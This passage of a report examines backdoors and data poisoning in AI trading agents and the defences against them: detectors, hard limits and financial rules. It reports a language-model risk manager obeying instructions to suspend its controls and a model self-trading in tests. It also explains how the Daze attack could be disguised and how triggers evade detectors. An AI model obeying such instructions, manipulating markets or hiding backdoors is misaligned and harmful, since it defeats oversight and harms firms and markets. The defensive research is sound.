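Training probably accounts for the smaller part of the risk that others will exploit a trading agent. The victim in Miot's work followed a hand-written rule, the misled traders in the work of Wang and colleagues learned only from the current session's orders, and the trend followers in Dou's model lost money without any training. False news also moved markets long before trading software existed. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the Great Stock Exchange Fraud of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with the news that Napoleon was dead, and London prices rose until the hoax was exposed.

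Pre-training can make a trading agent either harder or easier to exploit. A neural network can be harder to exploit because nobody, including its developer, can write down exactly what it will do, whereas a hand-written rule may be simple enough to guess from its orders. But a developer who writes a rule can also include a limit for extreme conditions, while a network's response to an order book unlike those in its training data is largely accidental. If the training sources are public, an attacker can search for exploitable responses in private, without risking money or alerting an exchange. Manipulative trades left in the historical data could add to the risk by training the agent to treat false orders as genuine. An attacker who knew of a trigger planted in the agent would not need to search for a weakness.

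Of the studies here, only the 2023 one attacked agents that had learned to trade by reinforcement learning, and it did not compare them with a hand-written trader. A direct test would need fairly few resources. Researchers could train 20 agents in ABIDES with different seeds and inputs, develop an attack on ten of them, and try it on the other ten. They could then run the same attack against a hand-written program and against agents trained on private data, and compare its effect with that of random orders of the same size.

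## Which defences work, and what do the rules require?

Hard limits on an agent's orders and losses are the most dependable defence, because they work even if nobody knows why the agent is misbehaving. Checks on data and code can keep out many attacks, but not false trades that are already in an exchange's records. Backdoor detectors work fairly well on game-playing agents, but nobody seems to have tested one on a trading agent. Financial rules cover the finished algorithm in detail, but they cover the origins of its training data and simulator much less.

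### Checking the data

A firm can record where each data file came from, who handled it, and its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single price. These records can reveal changes made after the firm received the file, but not data that was already false when it arrived.

A second supplier's data can reveal false prices from the first, but the firm has to compare every record. If an attacker altered 60 records in 10 million, the share that SleeperNets altered in the Bitcoin test, a random check of 1,000 records would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of them.

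Comparing two suppliers' data does not reveal tampering in a feed that both resell. Honest suppliers also differ, for example in how they round times or adjust old prices for share splits, so a small malicious change can be mistaken for an ordinary difference. Comparison also misses wash trades and spoof orders, because they reached the exchange and every honest supplier records them.

Nobody seems to have measured how many poisoned market records these checks would catch. The argument for using them is that they take little effort and few other defences work against a false price file.

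### Reading and freezing the code

Rathbun and colleagues write that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, their attack through a tampered simulator. As an immediate precaution, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators because a firm can inspect the code, though they caution that inspection can fail.

Daze could be hard for a reviewer to spot because it can run as a wrapper, a short piece of code that surrounds an ordinary simulator and runs each time the agent acts. An attacker could disguise it as domain randomisation, a standard technique that randomly varies a simulator's settings so that the agent learns to handle differences. Daze would not be obvious in the training logs either, since only 0.3 per cent of steps on the one-legged robot contained the random actions it uses as punishment.

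Daze may be easier to detect in a trading simulator. When the agent obeys the trigger, Daze returns the normal state without moving the simulation forward. A trading simulator normally keeps a clock and a list of orders, so a developer could search for steps in which the agent sent an order but neither changed. A careful attacker could falsify both, but the extra code would make the attack easier to spot.

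Pinning means installing one exact version of each software package and changing it only after a review. It is a good defence against attacks like the one on LiteLLM, because the malicious version was online for less than three hours. A firm that waited a week before accepting any update would not have installed it. Pinning does not help if the chosen version is already malicious, and it delays security fixes.

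### A second simulator

Training one agent in two independently built simulators probably does little against a backdoor. If the trigger appears only in the tampered simulator, the agent won't learn to ignore it by training in the clean one. As described earlier, extra practice against honest opponents had a limited effect on the backdoor that Liu and colleagues planted in a game.

It would be safer to train a separate agent in each simulator and let a trade go ahead only if both agents agree. A trigger planted in one simulator should affect only one of the agents. But agents without a trigger also disagree. If they differ on 5 per cent of decisions and make one decision a second, they will disagree 1,170 times in a trading session. That is too many for a person to review, so the firm would need an automatic rule, such as making the smaller of the two trades.

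This defence also requires the two simulators to be independent. If both use the same data file or software package, tampering with it can corrupt both agents.

### Training against an opponent

In adversarial training, a second program makes the simulated market difficult while the agent learns. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a market maker in 2020. The second program could control the price trend, how often orders arrived, and how readily the market maker's quotes filled. The table shows results over 100,000 runs in the standard market. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation, so it is not comparable with the earlier annual figures.

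| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Opponent controls order arrivals | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Opponent controls the price trend | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Opponent controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| One fixed market, with a penalty for inventory | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 |

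Training against the strongest opponent nearly halved the variation in the market maker's final wealth and reduced the average by less than 3 per cent. But a simple penalty for holding inventory achieved almost the same Sharpe ratio without an opponent. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by teaching the market maker to hold less inventory, since an opponent that controlled only order arrivals made the result slightly worse.

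Yang and Xu repeated the comparison in 19 simulated markets, judging each method by its average result in the worst tenth of runs. The 2020 method beat random-market training in only nine of the 19. Their own method, which has a stronger opponent and a market maker with memory, beat random-market training in 18 and the 2020 method in all 19. However, they may have tested a weaker form of the 2020 method, because their version lets the opponent choose market conditions only once per run, whereas the original let it change them at every step.

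The opponent in *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* alters economic indicators such as interest rates and inflation, and the agent has to infer the true state of the economy. The good results mentioned earlier came from tests that compared this method with nine others on nine funds tracking commodities, currencies and share indexes.

Adversarial training prepares an agent for bad conditions that the opponent can create. It does not remove a backdoor, because the opponent is unlikely to produce the trigger by chance. Adversarial training could even help hide an attack, because the random actions that Daze forces on an agent resemble a robustness technique. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this resemblance may explain why, in three of four Atari games, agents trained under Daze outscored agents poisoned by earlier attacks when the trigger was absent.

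### Searching a finished agent for a backdoor

Defenders can also check a trained agent for a backdoor by training an opponent to trigger it. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two-player games in which simulated humans or ants race or wrestle. The suspect agent was frozen, and the opponent was rewarded for the suspect's losses. The opponent acted for 10 or 40 steps and then stood still for 50. If the suspect collapsed while the opponent stood still, the opponent had probably found a trigger.

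In the worst case, a single search succeeded only 11.6 per cent of the time, so the researchers ran many searches from different starting positions. Together, the searches correctly classified all 50 backdoored agents and all 50 clean ones in each game. The triggers they found often looked different from the real ones but had the same effect.

Removing the backdoor was harder. Guo and colleagues replaced the suspect agent's bad responses with better ones and retrained it on the corrected examples, but this only partly restored its winning rate against an opponent using the trigger.

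The perfect detection score depends on backdoors that make an agent fail dramatically. A backdoor that makes a trading agent sell 10,000 shares at a slightly poor price would be less obvious. A search in a simulated market would also find ordinary weaknesses, such as an agent reacting to spoofing, and could not easily tell them from planted ones, though a firm would want to know about both.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for triggers by planning ahead, much as a chess program examines possible moves, and tries to use as few simulated runs as possible. It counts any sequence of opponent moves that leads to low returns as a trigger. After finding a trigger, it also uses planning to choose actions that limit the damage during live use.

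### Detecting a backdoor while the agent runs

A runtime detector checks each decision and can block it. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) first records 20,000 runs of the agent in a clean environment, then fits a Gaussian process to them. This is a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. When the agent makes a decision unlike those in the recordings, the model's uncertainty rises and the detector raises an alarm.

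The model needs a complete run to evaluate a decision, but a live detector has only the run so far. The detector therefore combines the run so far with each of many endings taken from recorded runs, discards the most extreme uncertainty values, and averages the rest.

The researchers measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoor decision gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. PolicyGuard averaged about 0.86 across seven games, both for triggers added to the screen and for triggers made of an opponent's moves.

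PolicyGuard was not always the best method. STRIP, an older detector, scored 0.90 on triggers added to the screen, although it needs to see the probability the agent gives each action. When the backdoor was a plain "if" statement that switches to a second, harmful policy, STRIP and three other older methods scored between 0.48 and 0.50, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard scored about 0.87. A person reading the code might easily find such a statement, so code review and runtime detection complement each other.

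#### Too many false alarms

An accuracy that looks good on a game could be useless for a fast trading agent. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of decisions affected by the trigger, $r$ is the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of normal decisions that set off a false alarm. Against the Inception attack described earlier, PolicyGuard caught 75 to 80 per cent of backdoor decisions in two Atari games and gave false alarms on about 10 per cent of normal ones.

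Suppose a trading agent makes 23,400 decisions in a session and the trigger appears once. At those rates, the detector would give about 2,340 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 3,000 would be real. The firm could raise the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

Markets would probably make the problem worse. Guo and Huang found that accuracy fell sharply once they added enough random noise to the agent's observations. A sudden change in the market could also make legitimate decisions look unfamiliar.

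*BehaviorGuard* uses only the agent's actions. It relies on the finding that backdoor training changes how often an agent chooses each action, particularly the rarest ones, and that traces of this change remain even when the trigger is absent. If the same is true of trading agents, a firm could look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. However, ordinary retraining also changes how often an agent chooses each action.

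#### Defences that fail when the attacker adapts

Some defences are claimed to work against any backdoor. BIRD is designed to detect the trigger, while state sanitisation is designed to remove it by stripping from each observation anything that does not fit clean data. Rathbun and colleagues argue that neither is universal, because both depend on what the trigger looks like, which the attacker can choose. They showed that an adapted trigger could get past state sanitisation in a game. In a market, a natural way to do this would be to make the trigger out of ordinary-looking orders.

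Guo and Huang report better results against attackers who know about their detector. They chose harmful actions that the detector considered normal and tried to train an agent to take them. The agent did not learn the backdoor until they had poisoned more than 40 per cent of the training data, and by then it also played badly without the trigger. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own defence, and designers rarely attack their own work as hard as others would.

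PolicyGuard also needs a clean environment to learn what normal behaviour looks like. A firm whose only simulator contains Daze has no such environment, so Rathbun and colleagues do not regard methods like PolicyGuard as an answer to their attack. An independently built simulator could provide a clean environment.

#### Settings that help or hurt

Ordinary training settings can also affect a backdoor. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 14,664 tests of techniques that help a neural network keep learning over a long period. Trading firms that retrain regularly might well use these techniques.

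The effects were largest when an attacker added the backdoor to an agent that had already finished training. Weight clipping, which caps the size of the network's parameters, cut the attack's success by an average of 17.5 per cent but reduced normal performance by 20.2 per cent. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for solutions that still work after small parameter changes, instead raised the attack's success rate on robot tasks from 17.8 to 32.6 per cent, and combining it with other techniques raised the rate to 41.8 per cent.

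The same experiments point to a signal that might help detect backdoors. Planting a backdoor made the training loss unusually "sharp", meaning that small changes to the parameters caused large changes in the loss. Ma and colleagues have not yet turned this into a working test, because normal sharpness varies greatly between tasks. SAM also removes nearly all of the extra sharpness, so an attacker who controls the training settings could use it to both hide and strengthen the backdoor.

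### Paper trading and gradual release

Paper trading, in which the agent sends no real orders, can expose technical faults such as a wrong unit in the live data. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because an attacker has no reason to produce the trigger when no money is at stake. The trigger could also occur by chance, but if it did so at one decision in a million, an agent making one decision a second would have only a 37 per cent chance of encountering it in 20 trading days.

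In a gradual release, the firm starts the agent with small real orders and increases their size in stages. This limits the cost of early mistakes but makes market impact hard to measure. In the earlier square-root law example, selling 1 per cent of a day's volume moved the price by 10 basis points, so an order one-hundredth as large should move it by only 1 basis point.

A share with a daily volatility of 200 basis points typically moves by about 55 basis points in half an hour. By the earlier formula for the number of cases needed to distinguish a loss from noise, the firm would need about 120 full-size half-hour sales to detect the impact, but about 12,000 pilot sales. It should therefore treat the impact of larger orders as unknown each time it raises the limit.

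Gradual release protects better against accidents than against attackers. An attacker with a backdoor can wait to trigger it until the agent is trading at full size, when the trigger is worth most. A firm that retrains its agent every week also has to decide whether each new version must go through all the stages again. If new versions skip the stages, an attacker can corrupt a later one.

### Hard limits outside the agent

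A hard limit is a rule in ordinary code that rejects an order or stops the agent. It depends only on the order, the position and the money lost, so it works the same way whether the problem is a simulator error, a market shock, a backdoor or a typing mistake.

The limit on order size has to be enforced outside the agent. In the tests described earlier from *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, when told to suspend its controls, a language model acting as risk manager obeyed more than 95 per cent of the time. Instructions from the agent or in the news cannot change a fixed limit. The limit should also run on a separate machine under separate passwords, so that malicious code in the agent's software cannot edit it.

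#### What a limit caps and what it allows

A fault could make the agent that has to sell 10,000 shares priced at 50 dollars send an order to sell 1,000 shares every second for half an hour. Without limits, it would sell 1.8 million shares. If it sold them at an average of 49.50 dollars and the firm had to buy back the excess at 50, the total loss would be about 900,000 dollars.

Now suppose the firm sets four limits:

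- No order can exceed 1,000 shares.
- The agent can't buy, or sell more than 10,000 shares in total.
- It can't sell below 49.50.
- It must stop once its sales have lost 2,000 dollars compared with a price of 50.

The limits on position and price alone cap the loss at 10,000 × 0.50, or 5,000 dollars. The loss limit lowers the cap further. If the agent has lost just under 2,000 dollars, it can still send one more order, which can lose up to 500. The most it can lose on its sales is therefore

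$$L_{\max} = 2{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times 0.50 = 2{,}500 \text{ dollars}$$

This assumes that the agent sends one order at a time and that the system updates the loss before accepting the next.

These limits still allow large losses. An attacker who makes the agent lose 1,900 dollars in one sale a day never reaches the loss limit, but costs the firm about 475,000 dollars over 250 trading days. If 20 agents share a backdoor, they could lose 50,000 dollars within minutes while each stays inside its own limits. The firm therefore also needs limits for all its agents together and for losses over weeks.

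Stopping the agent also has drawbacks. The firm still owns the unsold shares, and their price may keep falling. In a market drop not caused by manipulation, the rule against selling below 49.50 would stop the agent just when its owner most wants to sell. A rival who can make the agent reach its limit can also stop it from trading.

#### What limits cost in a test

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of such limits in 1,680 simulated sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models either bought a fixed quantity of shares or acted as market makers.

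Without limits, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions by sending an order that matched one of its own waiting orders. Adding a sentence about proper conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Limits that rejected such orders necessarily reduced it to zero. Self-trading was the only misconduct the study's rules detected in either model, so the result shows that the block worked but not that the models would avoid other misconduct.

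The limits also reduced the quantity that Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15 per cent. Most of the 89 rejected orders broke a rule on how many price levels the agent could use at once, and only 9 were rejected because of the cap on its total waiting orders. The amount of trading lost to the limits therefore depended heavily on the choice of rule, and the firm could have loosened the price-level rule without raising the cap on total waiting orders.

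Nandi and colleagues also point out that a limit on each order is not enough, because an agent can reach the same total with several smaller orders. Monitoring after the trade can catch patterns that limits miss. A detector trained to recognise normal trading flagged all 2,400 of the manipulative sessions they tested, but also 15 per cent of an honest large market maker's sessions.

### What the law requires of the finished algorithm

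In the United States, the main rule on trading limits is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule of 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or have an obviously wrong price or size. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a hedge fund's trading agent cannot switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

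The rule's first major test came on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated old code that no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded. The firm sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 for its customers. The fault was accidental, but it behaved much like a backdoor, staying harmless for years until a particular signal activated it. The SEC fined Knight 12 million dollars because its controls would not have stopped such orders, whatever their cause.

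The European Union has more detailed rules for algorithmic trading in a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6. A firm must test an algorithm before using it and again before any substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. It must then release the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits on things like the number and value of its orders and the size of its positions. The firm also needs a kill function that cancels all unfilled orders, limits on price and order size, and alerts within five seconds of a problem. An algorithm selling 1,000 shares a second could sell 5,000 in that time, so an alert cannot replace an automatic limit.

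RTS 6 also requires a record of each material software change, including who made it and who approved it. Such a record would have been useful at Two Sigma, where an employee allegedly altered live models for almost two years. The regulation makes firms responsible for software they buy as well as software they write. But it does not require them to trace training data or search for hidden triggers, and an agent with a well-made backdoor could pass the required tests. It also does not specify whether retraining an agent on new data, without changing its code, counts as a substantial update.

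### Which rules reach the training data and simulator?

Bank guidance on model risk comes closer to the training process. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to assess whether a model's data were accurate and relevant, and to have people independent of the developers test the model, even if it was bought. Similar principles from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority have applied since 2024. Such guidance mainly addresses honest errors. A bank could check that its price data were complete and suitable without looking for a planted pattern.

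Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, assess the risks and plan how to leave an important supplier. The law's definition of technology services includes data services provided on a continuing basis, so it can cover a market data subscription or cloud training. It is less likely to cover a free dataset that a developer downloads once.

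Technical standards under DORA also require firms to test software, including open-source code where feasible, before putting it into live use. A training simulator may never go into live use, even though the agent trained on it does, so it is unclear whether the requirement covers the simulator.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly covers data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading, so Article 15 does not cover an ordinary trading agent. The duty does not yet apply even to the systems on the list. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks. This could help a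 firm that builds an agent on such a model, but it does not cover the firm's own trading data.

| Rule | Origin of training data | Simulator | Finished algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | No | No | Yes, through limits on orders |
| RTS 6 | No specific duty | Only as a testing environment | Yes, through testing, release and limits |
| Bank model-risk guidance | Quality and relevance, but little on tampering | As part of how the bank developed the model | Yes, through independent testing |
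| DORA | Yes, for continuing data services | Possibly, through supplier and software rules | Yes, as part of the firm's technology |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, including poisoning | Not by name | Yes, but only for high-risk uses, which exclude trading |

General duties can fill some of the gaps. The SEC penalised Two Sigma for how it handled weaknesses in its models, without needing a special rule on model tampering. A regulator could treat a firm that ignored warnings about its training data the same way, but probably after clients had lost money.

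### What supervisors have said about AI

Supervisors have mostly warned about AI and explained how existing rules apply to it. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Its oversight report for 2026 also warns about AI agents that act beyond what their users intended, and about badly designed reward functions that lead agents to harm investors or markets. The warning about reward functions applies directly to reinforcement learning, although it concerns mistakes in the reward more than sabotage.

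The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might learn to exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies, or to increase market stress because it is profitable. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from major economies, said AI's main risks included dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour across firms, cyberattacks and poor data quality. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, raised similar concerns about data, outside suppliers and malicious use in March 2025.

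These statements make it harder for a firm to argue later that it could not have foreseen the risk, but they create no new duty to trace a training file or inspect a simulator.
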